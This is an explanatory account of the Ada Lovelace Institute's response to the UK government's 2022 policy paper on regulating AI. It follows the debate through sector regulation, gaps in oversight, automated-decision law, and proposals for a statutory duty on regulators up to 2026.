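# The Ada Lovelace Institute's response to the UK's 2022 policy paper on regulating AI

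## The 2022 policy paper and the Institute's response

In July 2022 the UK government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for finance, medicines, broadcasting and data protection, should each regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in their own field, with no new AI law or AI regulator. A short list of shared principles, with no legal force at first, would keep their approaches broadly consistent. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set out the plan in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), or the 2022 policy paper, which opened a call for views that ran from 18 July to 26 September. The Ada Lovelace Institute had an obvious interest in the plan because it had published its own design for UK AI regulation less than eight months earlier.

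The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body with no regulatory powers. It works through reports, briefings and evidence to Parliament. Its July 2023 briefing, *Regulating AI in the UK*, gives its mission as making data and AI work for people and society, which it takes to include a just distribution of the benefits. The Nuffield Foundation funds the Institute, according to UKTN's *UK AI regulation has 'significant gaps'* (2023).

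### What the Institute asked for in 2021

In September 2021 the government promised to publish a white paper on AI regulation, a formal statement of policy that is often a step towards legislation, in early 2022. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) set out what the Institute wanted in the white paper. The Institute published the report on 29 November 2021, after two workshops that spring with academics, civil servants, regulators and civil society organisations.

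Farmer and Parker argued that AI systems raise the same legal questions wherever they are used: who acted, what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and who was in control. But a system that picks job applicants poses quite different practical questions from one that sets the terms of a loan. Regulators therefore have to treat the general properties of AI consistently while attending to each use. Farmer and Parker doubted that any existing framework, whether from finance, medicine, product safety or consumer law, could cover the whole economy without substantial changes. AI systems tend to fall within the remits of several regulators or into the gaps between them. The report proposed building a framework from first principles and borrowing techniques from older regimes where they fit.

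Most of the Institute's requests concerned rules and the people who would apply them. It asked the government to say clearly what it meant by AI and when it would intervene. It wanted a central function to oversee statutory rules for AI that applied across sectors, and it wanted each regulator to be required to write a code of practice for its own field. It also asked for regulators to get more money for analysis and enforcement, support for experiments and public participation, formal ways to share staff and intelligence, and possibly new powers.

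Farmer and Parker argued that officials would miss some harms, so they also asked for measures to help people outside the state find them. They wanted ministers to use British influence over international standards to make AI systems easier to audit, and to strengthen legal protection for the journalists, academics, whistleblowers and "citizen auditors" who expose problems.

The report's title anticipates the objection that regulation slows innovation. Farmer and Parker argued that clear rules let companies take risks without worrying about unknown legal exposure, give the public reason to trust the products, and keep foreign markets open to British firms. Their examples were the life sciences and financial technology, two strong UK sectors with robust rules. These examples show that strict rules and success can coexist, but not that the rules caused the success. The report deliberately did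 not question the government's assumption that wider use of AI would raise growth.

Farmer and Parker reserved "regulation" for hard, codified rules set by governments, and used "governance" for norms, voluntary codes and other soft measures. By these definitions, much of what the government proposed the next summer was governance.

### How the 2022 policy paper worked

In July 2022, the government published an overview of its "emerging thinking", with a foreword by the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries. It had not published a white paper early that year, and it again promised one, now by the end of the year.

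DCMS began by noting that the UK had no law written for AI, but that existing laws already covered many uses of it. Data protection law, for instance, has specific requirements on automated decisions. The department found four problems with these laws and how they were enforced: firms could not tell how the law applied to them, regulators' remits overlapped, their powers differed, and some risks were not adequately covered. As an example of differing powers, it noted that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law.

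DCMS proposed regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself, which it called a context-specific approach. It compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, general-purpose inventions whose dangers depend on where people use them. It therefore saw no need for a detailed legal definition. The government would name two core characteristics of AI, and each regulator would work out a fuller definition for its own sector.

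The first characteristic was adaptiveness. An AI system learns patterns that people cannot easily discern in data, so its results can be very hard to explain. The second was autonomy. The system acts without continuous human control, so responsibility is hard to assign. A self-driving car has both characteristics because it learns from driving data and controls its own speed and direction. Regulators therefore have to worry about how it will handle unfamiliar situations and who is liable for a crash. DCMS considered setting no boundaries and leaving the matter entirely to regulators, but decided against this because businesses and the public would have no common idea of what the rules covered, and courts might define AI differently across sectors.

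DCMS also proposed delegating to existing regulators, who would identify and rank the risks in their fields and decide at what level of risk extra requirements should begin. It wanted them to concentrate on real, identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to try guidance or voluntary measures first. Its worked example was a start-up with a customer-service product built on a large language model. The company hopes to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it cannot estimate the cost of compliance. Under the plan, the relevant regulators would issue coordinated guidance and the company would build the requirements into its product. The case is harder than DCMS made it look, because one product would answer to several regulators at once and DCMS had not yet settled who would make sure that their guidance agreed.

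To hold the system together, DCMS proposed six cross-sectoral principles, which built on a set from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. In substance they were:

1. Organisations should use AI safely.
2. AI systems should be technically secure and work as designed.
3. They should be appropriately transparent and explainable.
4. Considerations of fairness should form part of their design and use.
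5. An identifiable person or company should carry legal responsibility for them.
6. People should have a way to contest outcomes or obtain redress.

Regulators would have wide discretion over what these principles meant. Each would define fairness for its own sector and could decide that it was not relevant in some contexts. DCMS thought that opaque reasoning posed no substantial risk in most settings, but allowed that a regulator might prohibit unexplainable decisions altogether where the stakes were high, as in a tribunal. The sixth principle was "subject to considerations of context and proportionality", and the department did not intend the list to create an extensive new framework of individual rights. How much the principle helped someone refused a loan by an algorithm would therefore depend on how the regulator in that field applied it.

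The principles would also be non-statutory at first, meaning no Act of Parliament would make them binding. DCMS wanted to be able to monitor the scheme and change it as the technology developed. It expected to legislate only in exceptional cases, but promised to keep the need for legislation under review. It did not rule out legislating to update regulators' powers or create new institutions, for example.

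Much of this deliberately departed from the approach of the European Union, which had published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The UK government's press release for the plan, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, promoted a less centralised approach than the EU's, with regulators such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applying the principles. DCMS granted that the EU's relatively fixed definition of AI, which grew out of product safety law, could help to harmonise rules across many countries, but thought it was too coarse for Britain and might hold back innovation. It also objected that a single, central list of risks and remedies would treat similar-looking uses alike even where the danger differed, soon go out of date, and waste the knowledge of specialist regulators. DCMS acknowledged that its own approach would be less uniform.

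These are good reasons not to fix a list of risks in law, but weaker reasons to reject binding rules altogether. A statute can set broad duties and leave the detail to regulators, roughly as Farmer and Parker had proposed.

In a footnote to the point about similar uses in different contexts, DCMS cited *Regulating AI in Europe* (March 2022), which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *GDC submission* to the United Nations lists as an expert legal opinion commissioned by the Institute. Ministers were using the Institute's work on the EU draft to support a domestic plan that left out much of what the Institute had asked for in the UK.

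In its call for views, the government gave respondents ten weeks to answer six groups of questions. It asked what the main challenges, gaps, overlaps and contradictions were in the existing system, whether it was right to work through established regulators according to context, and whether shared principles were a good idea and anything was missing from the list. It also asked how it should put the approach into practice and coordinate guidance, what difficulties businesses would face across borders, and whether respondents knew of robust data for judging if the approach was working.

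### The record of the Institute's response

Searches have found no public text of an Institute submission to the call for views, so it is unknown whether the Institute sent one. If it did, the submission's date, authors, requests and overall verdict are also unknown.

Other bodies' responses are easier to trace. The CMA's published response stressed the tools regulators would need against the most harmful practices. The ICO's reply is on its *DCMS consultation* (2022) page. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, addresses the first three questions in turn in its *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper*.

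The Institute submitted written evidence (GAI0086) to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which opened an inquiry into AI governance on 20 October 2022, just over three weeks after the government's call for views closed. The inquiry covered the government's proposals, among other subjects, and set a deadline of 25 November for written evidence. It was separate from the call for views, whose responses went to DCMS. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, based its evidence to the committee on its earlier response to the government. The Institute may have done the same, but nothing on the record establishes this.

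The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report under the committee's new name, draws three points from GAI0086, none of which is a judgement on the 2022 plan as a whole. The Institute attributed the lead of certain AI developers to the large amounts of data they held. It proposed a law to give researchers access to the biggest technology companies' data, so that a wider range of organisations could develop AI. It also wanted developers, providers (including intermediaries) and end users to have obligations at the point of deployment. This last point is relevant to the fifth principle, because DCMS had asked for an identifiable person to be responsible, while the Institute wanted duties all along the supply chain.

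The Institute came closer to a judgement in 2023, when the white paper appeared. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Briefing on AI White Paper* (2023) followed in March and refers back to *Regulate to innovate* and the 2022 policy paper, but its subject is the later plan. On 24 May Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Institute and a former government official, gave oral evidence to the same committee, also about the 2023 version. He saw "a lot of advantages to the context-specific approach" and thought the hard part would be implementing the principles. In a statement the following February (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), he credited ministers with strengthening an approach that had been "initially light-touch".

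Together with the 2021 requests, these remarks suggest that the Institute had few objections to regulating AI by context but wanted considerably more legal backing and funding for it. This is an inference from what the Institute published before and after the call for views, and is no substitute for the missing submission.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the long report behind the July briefing, includes the 2022 policy paper in a timeline. It describes the paper as an outline of the "broad contours" of the government's approach but does not assess it there. The report lists *Regulate to innovate* and the Institute's commentary on the EU's AI Act among the work it builds on, but does not mention a 2022 submission.

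In the same report, the Institute claimed some success, writing that the government had adopted several recommendations from *Regulate to innovate*, such as statutory rules for AI that apply across sectors and new central functions, meaning tasks done once on behalf of all regulators. The claim about central functions is fair for the 2023 white paper, but the one about statutory rules is too generous. The 2022 principles did apply across sectors, but they were not statutory, and the 2023 principles were not to be statutory at the outset either. The government expected to later introduce a duty on regulators to have regard to them.

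The main policy documents and parliamentary proceedings after the call for views were:

- 29 March 2023: the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Command Paper 815).
- 31 August 2023: the interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose inquiry ran until 28 May 2024 according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023).
- 6 February 2024: the government's response to the white paper consultation (Command Paper 1019), under the same title as the white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.
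- 13 January 2025: the government response in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) (Command Paper 1242).
- 4 June 2026: a House of Lords Grand Committee debate, available from Parallel Parliament (2026).

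## Gaps between the sector regulators

Under the 2022 policy paper, a principle such as fairness would take effect only through the regulator for each field. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers is regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which already writes rules for lenders and can punish those that break them. The fairness principle would also cover a shop that uses AI to sift job applications, but no sector regulator has the job of applying it there.

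No submission from the Institute to the call for views is on record, so the best guide to its thinking in 2022 is what it had published by then. Farmer and Parker had warned of both gaps and overlaps in 2021. In 2022 the Institute published *Countermeasures*, which called for new legislation on biometrics, data measured from the human body such as faces, fingerprints, gait and tone of voice. *Countermeasures* drew on a legal review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder and on a panel of 50 members of the public. The Institute concluded that people did not accept biometric technology without safeguards, and that existing law did not effectively provide them.

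### Where no regulator is in charge

The Institute set out the wider problem in July 2023. Britain had historically built up regulatory oversight in some fields, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued, while AI posed significant risks in others, and the two sets overlapped only in part. It listed four areas where nobody had clear overall charge:

- Recruitment and employment, which regulators do not monitor comprehensively even inside regulated sectors. A bank's lending software may therefore get close attention while its hiring software gets little.
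- Public services such as education and policing, which have an uneven network of regulators.
- The work of central government departments, such as paying benefits and detecting tax fraud, which often has no direct regulator.
- Unregulated parts of the private sector, such as retail.

The public bodies on this list have a specific equality duty, and human rights and administrative law also bind them. The Institute acknowledged these extra constraints, but pointed out that they do not determine who should apply the AI principles to a benefits system or to government purchasing.

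A defender of the 2022 plan could also reply that general laws still apply in fields that have no regulator of their own. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, applies in every sector, and so does the Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *AI regulation in the UK* that Britain has no list of banned AI applications like the EU's, but a company can still break data protection, employment, equality or competition law by using AI. Whether the coverage argument succeeds therefore depends on how well these laws work where no sector regulator enforces them.

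### Three cases of AI harm

The Institute commissioned another law firm, AWO, to find out. AWO examined three situations in which AI might cause unintended harm: an employer uses software to manage shifts, a lender analyses biometric data as part of a mortgage application, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chatbot to advise benefits applicants. For each one, the lawyers assessed how well the law would protect a person before and after the harm. They assumed that the government would carry out its 2023 plans and that Parliament would pass the data protection bill then before it.

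| | Shift software | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements to consider in advance | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance that a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Person's ability to discover and prove the harm | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Practicality of using that right | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

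The mortgage applicant fares best overall because finance has its own rules, regulator and complaints service. The FCA's rules apply on top of the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and AWO thought that together they might stop the lender from using the tool in the way described. The FCA is also more likely to act than a regulator that covers the whole economy, because it covers one sector and has strong enforcement powers. Consumer bodies can alert it to a problem through a "super-complaint", a formal complaint made on behalf of many people. An applicant who has been harmed can rely on the FCA's rules as well as general law, and can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman free of charge.

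Yet AWO judged the algorithm's reasoning too opaque for even this applicant to identify the harm, despite the UK GDPR's rights to information. The free ombudsman would be little help, because the applicant is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

Employment law gives some protection over statements of pay, so the shift worker is more likely to find out, but they can do less about it. Claims under the UK GDPR go to the civil courts. An employment tribunal can hear other claims, but only from people with the right employment status or a characteristic that equality law protects. Neither route deals with a general worsening of working conditions. Data protection law also allows some automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. In its response to the government, the trade union federation TUC (2023) expected employers to argue routinely that theirs were necessary for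 the employment contract.

The benefits applicant had the weakest protection before any harm occurred. AWO found that the UK GDPR probably did not rule out the chatbot, that the guidance for public bodies was not binding, and that nobody monitored whether those bodies followed it. Prevention would depend entirely on the ICO, which took a light-touch approach to the public sector. After the harm, the applicant could use the DWP's own complaints scheme, appeal the benefit decision and go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The DWP scheme might not cover all the losses caused by bad advice, but AWO still considered this route practical.

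In the chatbot case, the applicant has no sector regulator to prevent the harm but has a workable way to complain about it. This complicates the Institute's argument, because it means part of the gap can be closed without creating a regulator for every field.

AWO argued that general law did not reliably protect people because the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not realistically enforce it thoroughly enough. The two regulators lacked sufficient powers, resources and information, and had not always fully used the powers they had. That leaves many people dependent on the courts, which are slow and expensive. Civil society experts told an Institute workshop that backlogs often prevent people from getting a remedy even there.

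The ratings are lawyers' judgements on three invented cases that the Institute chose. They are good evidence of how the law would work in those cases, but not of how often people suffer such harms. Finance is also an unusually favourable example of a regulated sector, so the comparison cannot show how much of the mortgage applicant's advantage comes from having any specialist regulator and how much from having a strong one.

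### The case for regulating by sector

The mortgage case also supports the government's model, because the applicant gets better protection when an organisation that knows lending can apply rules written for lenders. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that established regulators in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals could plausibly build the AI principles into their existing checks. Michael Birtwistle had already told MPs, on the Institute's behalf, that the context-specific approach had a lot of advantages.

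The doctor and broadcaster Kevin Fong also argued for specialist rules in medicine, at a hearing before MPs and peers transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that medical AI can do irreversible damage to many people at once, and that the thalidomide disaster of the 1950s and early 1960s showed what happens when regulation is weak. A new AI regulator would have to acquire the experience with such risks that a body already testing medicines and devices has built up over decades.

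Sector regulation is also quick to start, but again only in fields that already have a regulator. An existing regulator can publish guidance under its current powers, whereas a new statutory regulator needs an Act of Parliament, staff and time.

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, responded on the day the policy paper came out. In *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), techUK's director of technology and innovation, Sue Daley, welcomed the plan's attention to context and its aim of avoiding duplication or contradiction between regulatory regimes. She also urged ministers to finish the white paper, because innovators wanted certainty and companies were already adapting to proposals from abroad. techUK's first meeting with members to discuss its formal response was scheduled for two days later.

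techUK and the Institute were mostly worried about different failures. When regulators overlap, a company may have to satisfy two sets of rules for one product. When they leave a gap, the company may have less to do, and the cost falls on the person whom the product harms. A plan that cuts duplication can therefore please industry without helping the shift worker. And reliance on sectors does not guarantee consistency even for companies, as a witness told a parliamentary inquiry in December 2025. According to the transcript from UK Parliament, the witness thought that sector rules could draw on professional expertise, in law for example, but might also fragment regulation.

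The harder question for the Institute was what to add to sector regulation for everyone outside the well-regulated sectors. It did not need to argue against sector regulation itself.

### The white paper and the proposed AI ombudsman

Ministers kept the sector model in the 2023 white paper but gave a central team the task of looking for gaps. The team would monitor risks across the economy, scan for new developments and analyse where regulation fell short. This was an improvement on leaving the search to individual regulators, which have little reason to look for problems outside their remits. But any gaps the team found would still need to be filled, and ministers did not intend it to become an AI regulator.

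The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the government to say how the principles would apply where responsibility was missing or spread across several bodies. It suggested that ministers could widen the remits of existing regulators or create a "backstop regulator" to enforce the principles where nobody else did. It also asked for a single public statement of people's rights when they deal with AI.

The Institute proposed an AI ombudsman, which would give people harmed as citizens, consumers or workers one place to complain, whichever law applied. The ombudsman would try to resolve the complaint or direct the person to the right regulator. It would also tell government what kinds of harm people were reporting, which mattered because AWO had found that regulators often lacked information. The Institute thought an ombudsman would also take the individual's side, whereas regulators have to balance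 competing interests.

The Institute saw an imbalance in the government's plans. Businesses were to get a joint advice service from several regulators and a "sandbox", a supervised setting for testing products, but members of the public had no equivalent help with seeking redress. There was demand for such help. In a national survey that the Institute published in June 2023, 59% of people said clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with the technology.

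The Institute asked for a pilot of the ombudsman, which it called a relatively modest investment. Starting small was sensible because the idea had unsolved problems. The ombudsman would need expertise in many fields and have to work closely with existing regulators and ombudsmen. Where no binding rule covered the harm, as with the shift worker's poorer conditions, it might have little to enforce. It would also depend on people knowing that AI had affected them, which was the problem in AWO's mortgage case.

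In recruitment, the UK government turned to guidance. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* advises organisations to decide what kind of AI system they want, and why, before they invite bids from suppliers, with the aim of following the UK's AI principles. Conscientious employers can use this advice, but it does not provide anyone for rejected applicants to complain to.

### Automated decisions and data protection law

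Weakening general law matters most where no sector regulator protects people, because they have to rely on general law instead. The Institute objected to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill for this reason. Ministers introduced the revised bill in March 2023, the same month as the white paper.

The dispute centred on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which, with a few exceptions, prohibited organisations from making solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on people. The bill would have lifted the prohibition for many types of decision and instead required safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that this would protect people less in practice. Under a prohibition, the organisation has to show that an exception applies, whereas a right to contest relies on the affected person to notice the decision and act.

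The bill would also have loosened the duty to assess risky uses of data in advance and limited the ICO's freedom to issue guidance independently of government. The Institute called the changes a "serious misstep" at a time when powerful AI tools were spreading across the economy. The government argued that the changes would reduce the cost of complying with data protection law.

Parliament had not passed the Conservative government's bill by the 2024 general election. The next government, Labour, dropped the plan to loosen advance assessments but kept the central change, which the Institute had opposed, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially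 sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

### The human rights inquiry

Birtwistle returned to Parliament on 29 October 2025 to give evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said AI was regulated in the UK "but only incidentally and not well". His list of fields without a regulator had barely changed since 2023: employment, recruitment, and large parts of the public sector such as benefits and tax. Education regulators still had no explicit remit over the technology schools used. He thought the new Act was likely to make redress harder as more organisations automated their decisions.

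He also described two gaps that a list of sectors does not show. The first is in the supply chain. Very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI, except in safety-critical fields such as medicine. If a large model tends to discriminate, every product built on it can do the same, and the organisations using those products may be unable to test for it. Birtwistle told the committee that the medicines regulator can look back along its supply chain but most other regulators cannot.

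The other gap appears when software takes over a human role. Society licenses drivers, doctors and teachers and gives them reasons to look after the people they serve, but it cannot license software in the same way. The Institute soon published more on this subject in *The Regulation of Delegation*, a report on AI assistants. AWO, which did the legal analysis, raised concerns about gaps in protection as more people used AI assistants.

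*Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on research led by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, similarly found that existing workplace rules left the harms of AI management largely unaddressed. One such harm was that managers could lose the ability to control, or even understand, decisions made in their name.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The MPs and peers described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and concluded that gaps would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Their examples included systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and others that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. By then at least 13 regulators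 had remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none was dedicated to it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further than proposing an ombudsman. Its notice *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published with its report, called for a single independent oversight body, set up by law, to take people's concerns about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, and warned that merely having a person somewhere in the process did not amount to meaningful human involvement. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee's 20 recommendations included a ban on inferring emotions. Birtwistle had told the committee that Network Rail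 and Transport for London were piloting technology that tried to infer people's inner states.

These proposals would fill more of the gaps than the Institute's pilot, because the new body could act without waiting for an individual complaint. They would also bring back the problem the sector model was meant to avoid, because one organisation would have to understand lending, schools and policing well enough to judge AI in each, or rely on the existing regulators to do so.

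Ministers have not accepted the case for such a body. Nine days after the report, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to a different committee that the government was still examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group posted campaigners' *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which complained that the reply had not appeared.

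## Whether the principles should bind regulators in law

The 2022 policy paper did not oblige even strong regulators to apply the AI principles. The Institute wanted Parliament to change this. Parliament could leave the principles as guidance, give regulators a duty to have regard to them, or turn them into rules that regulators enforce directly.

For example, if an exam board used AI to mark essays and refused to explain the marks to candidates, Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, would have to decide what to do about the transparency principle.

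If the principle is only guidance, Ofqual can ask the board for explanations and back the request with any suitable powers it already has. Ofqual can also ignore the principle, because the law doesn't require it to take guidance into account.

A duty to have regard would oblige Ofqual to consider transparency when it set its policy on AI marking. If it did not, a court could overturn the policy. But Ofqual could consider transparency properly and still decide that explaining every mark would delay the results too much. The duty would not give Ofqual new powers or place new obligations on the exam board.

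Under a directly enforceable rule, exam boards themselves would have to explain marks given by AI. Ofqual could order a board to comply and penalise it for refusing, within the limits of the Act. Ofqual could not drop the requirement because it preferred faster results.

### The government's case for waiting

The government chose guidance in 2022, mainly so that it could revise the principles as the technology changed. DCMS also thought many regulators could already apply the principles under their existing powers. It admitted that some could not, but proposed to consider updating those regulators' powers individually, and saw no need for every regulator to have equal powers. DCMS noted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot issue fines but can pursue damages through judicial review. However, in judicial review a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, so it is little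 help when the software belongs to a private employer.

Ministers put the case more strongly in the 2023 white paper, warning that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements on businesses could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances. They reduced the six principles to five, mostly by merging safe use with technical security, and kept those on transparency, fairness, accountability and redress.

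The five principles would have no statutory footing at first. After an initial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to them, unless its own monitoring showed that the principles were working without legislation. Ministers would therefore decide both when there was time to legislate and whether legislation was needed.

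The government's point about timing was a stronger argument against detailed rules for businesses than against a duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the 2022 policy paper, and a detailed AI statute drafted that summer might well have needed changes by the following spring. A duty to have regard binds only regulators, and Parliament could write it so that ministers could revise the principles without a new Act. Waiting also had drawbacks for businesses. In the same white paper, the government reported complaints from industry that the lack of AI regulation across sectors was causing uncertainty and inconsistency.

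### The Institute's case for legal force

In 2021 the Institute had proposed statutory rules and compulsory codes of practice, which went well beyond a duty to have regard. Farmer and Parker also argued that a regulator cannot audit an AI system properly without access to its code, data and the infrastructure it runs on, which not every regulator has the legal power to demand.

The Institute's known work from 2022, such as its call for a biometrics law, does not directly address the legal force of the government's principles. Its detailed argument about a legal duty on regulators dates from July 2023, when it was responding to the white paper.

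In that report, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that regulators might disregard the principles if they seemed to conflict with duties Parliament had already imposed. The government had acknowledged that some regulators feared they might "lack the statutory basis" to consider the principles. This argument is the strongest part of the Institute's case, because even a regulator that wants to apply the principles may have to put its legal duties first.

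In its sixth recommendation, the Institute called for a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but it thought this duty alone would be too weak. A regulator could satisfy it by telling the government it had considered the principles, or by offering minimal evidence of this. The Institute therefore wanted regulators to report to Parliament on their progress against set performance indicators, and to publish open data that outsiders could use to judge whether the whole system was reducing risks. It also wanted a formal procedure for regulators to notify the government of risks that existing rules handled badly, and for the government to consider them and respond.

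Reporting would make it easier to see when regulators neglect the principles, but Parliament would still have to act. If the indicators were poorly chosen, regulators could also get credit for publishing guidance whether or not anyone followed it.

In its seventh recommendation, the Institute asked ministers to explore a common set of powers for all regulators, including wider powers to request information from companies that develop, deploy or use AI and, where appropriate, to make them publish it. Education regulators, for example, could not compel organisations to publish particular data or give it to their users. Under the proposal, some companies might also have to notify regulators when they began developing a higher-risk system.

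The Institute also wanted regulators to be able to act before a product reached the public. Many regulators look at technology only when someone sells or uses it. By then, the organisation using the tool may be responsible for a fault that only its developer can fix. Regulators could in theory set safety requirements for developers in advance, but the Institute doubted that their existing powers made this feasible.

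The two recommendations depend on each other. Even with a duty, a regulator may be unable to tell whether a system is fair if it lacks the power to inspect it. It may also never use its inspection powers, however ample, if it has no duty to act.

DCMS's objection to equal powers still has some force, because a medicines regulator and an exams regulator deal with different dangers. A power to demand source code may be essential for one and excessive for the other. The Institute asked ministers to consider the case for common powers, but had not worked out which powers every regulator needed. A shared minimum, such as the power to obtain information, would be easier to justify than identical penalties.

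### The Oxford response

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Gillis (2022), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered the call for views with *Written Evidence on ‘Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI’*. They agreed that shared principles could be useful but argued that these would not be enough. They were most worried about what the principles meant. Fairness has many competing definitions, so a company could "shop" for the one that made its product look best without changing anything important. Compliance with such an abstract principle would also be hard to check.

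Mittelstadt and his colleagues wanted the government to draw on the definitions of fairness already in UK law and to consider adding privacy as a principle. They also proposed using counterfactual explanations and a statistical test called Conditional Demographic Disparity. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if they had repaid an earlier debt. Conditional Demographic Disparity, which the Oxford researchers had developed, compares outcomes between legally protected groups. If a parole system released Black prisoners at a lower rate than others, users of the test would see the difference and have to decide whether it was intentional.

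The Institute and the Oxford researchers found different weaknesses in the same plan. A regulator with a duty to have regard to "fairness" could still accept a weak definition of it, and a precise definition would achieve little if regulators were free to ignore it. Mittelstadt and colleagues did not say which legal powers would stop regulators from ignoring a definition. They left blank the questions about what the regulatory system would need and about coordinating guidance.

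Their evidence also gives some support to the government's preference for flexibility. They argued that fairness in UK law is a contextual standard that courts develop through their judgments, and that it should not become a fixed numerical threshold. A statute that required one statistical test everywhere would contradict that.

Other academics wanted more than a duty to have regard to the principles. The University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy argued in its *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023) that the principles themselves should be mandatory.

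### The Institute's claim of influence

In its July 2023 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute claimed that the government had adopted its proposal for "domain-neutral statutory rules for AI systems". Three pages later, it contradicted this claim, writing of the principles that regulators would have "no legal obligation to take them into account".

A kinder reading is that the Institute was counting the promised duty before it existed. But the duty would have been a rule for regulators, whereas the 2021 proposal was for rules about AI systems. It is also unclear how much credit the Institute deserves for the cross-sectoral principles, since DCMS had openly built on the OECD's.

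### Public support for AI laws

The Institute could also point to public opinion. In June 2023, it and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a survey of a nationally representative sample about 17 uses of AI. They asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The most common answer that the Ada Lovelace Institute reported was laws and regulations to guide its use, which 62% of people wanted, while 56% wanted to know that personal information was safe and 54% wanted clear explanations of how AI works.

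When asked who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 41% of survey respondents chose an independent regulator, more than chose anyone else. Among people aged 18 to 24, 43% chose the companies developing AI, compared with 17% of people over 55.

Support for laws appears to have grown. In a nationally representative survey in 2025, 72% of the UK public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *News & events* page.

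These are good reasons to think most people want some AI law, but they do not show which kind. "Laws and regulations" could mean a duty on regulators, direct rules for companies or better enforcement of data protection law. The question was also about comfort, so people did not have to weigh legal protection against the slower innovation that ministers feared.

### The postponed duty

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the government's white paper as a first effort but warned that its approach already risked falling behind the technology. The committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, and for a review of whether regulators needed new powers. It thought that a bill would help Britain lead on AI governance, and that if Britain delayed, EU or US rules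 might become the default even if they were less effective.

The government did not introduce such a bill. In February 2024 it published its response to the white paper consultation, which had drawn 409 written submissions. The government reported that most respondents to the question about a duty agreed it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates while leaving them flexibility. Nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and around a third wanted further targeted legislation. Many suggested wider powers for regulators, particularly to investigate AI.

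Other respondents thought that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation. They recommended a trial period without a duty, partly to see how the principles interacted with existing law.

Ministers sided with the cautious group. They repeated that they anticipated introducing the duty, but said they would evaluate "whether it is necessary and effective" to do so. They had asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and would use the plans to help decide. They also promised to work with regulators to look for gaps in the regulators' powers and remits, and announced new funding for regulators' AI skills.

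The regulators' plans could show whether willing organisations were making progress. They were less useful for judging what would happen when a principle conflicted with a regulator's legal duties, because the regulator might leave such conflicts out of its plan.

### The AI bill since 2024

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek suitable legislation but did not name an AI bill.

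This promise differed from the 2023 duty because a law for the developers of powerful models could pass without requiring the FCA or Ofqual to consider fairness.

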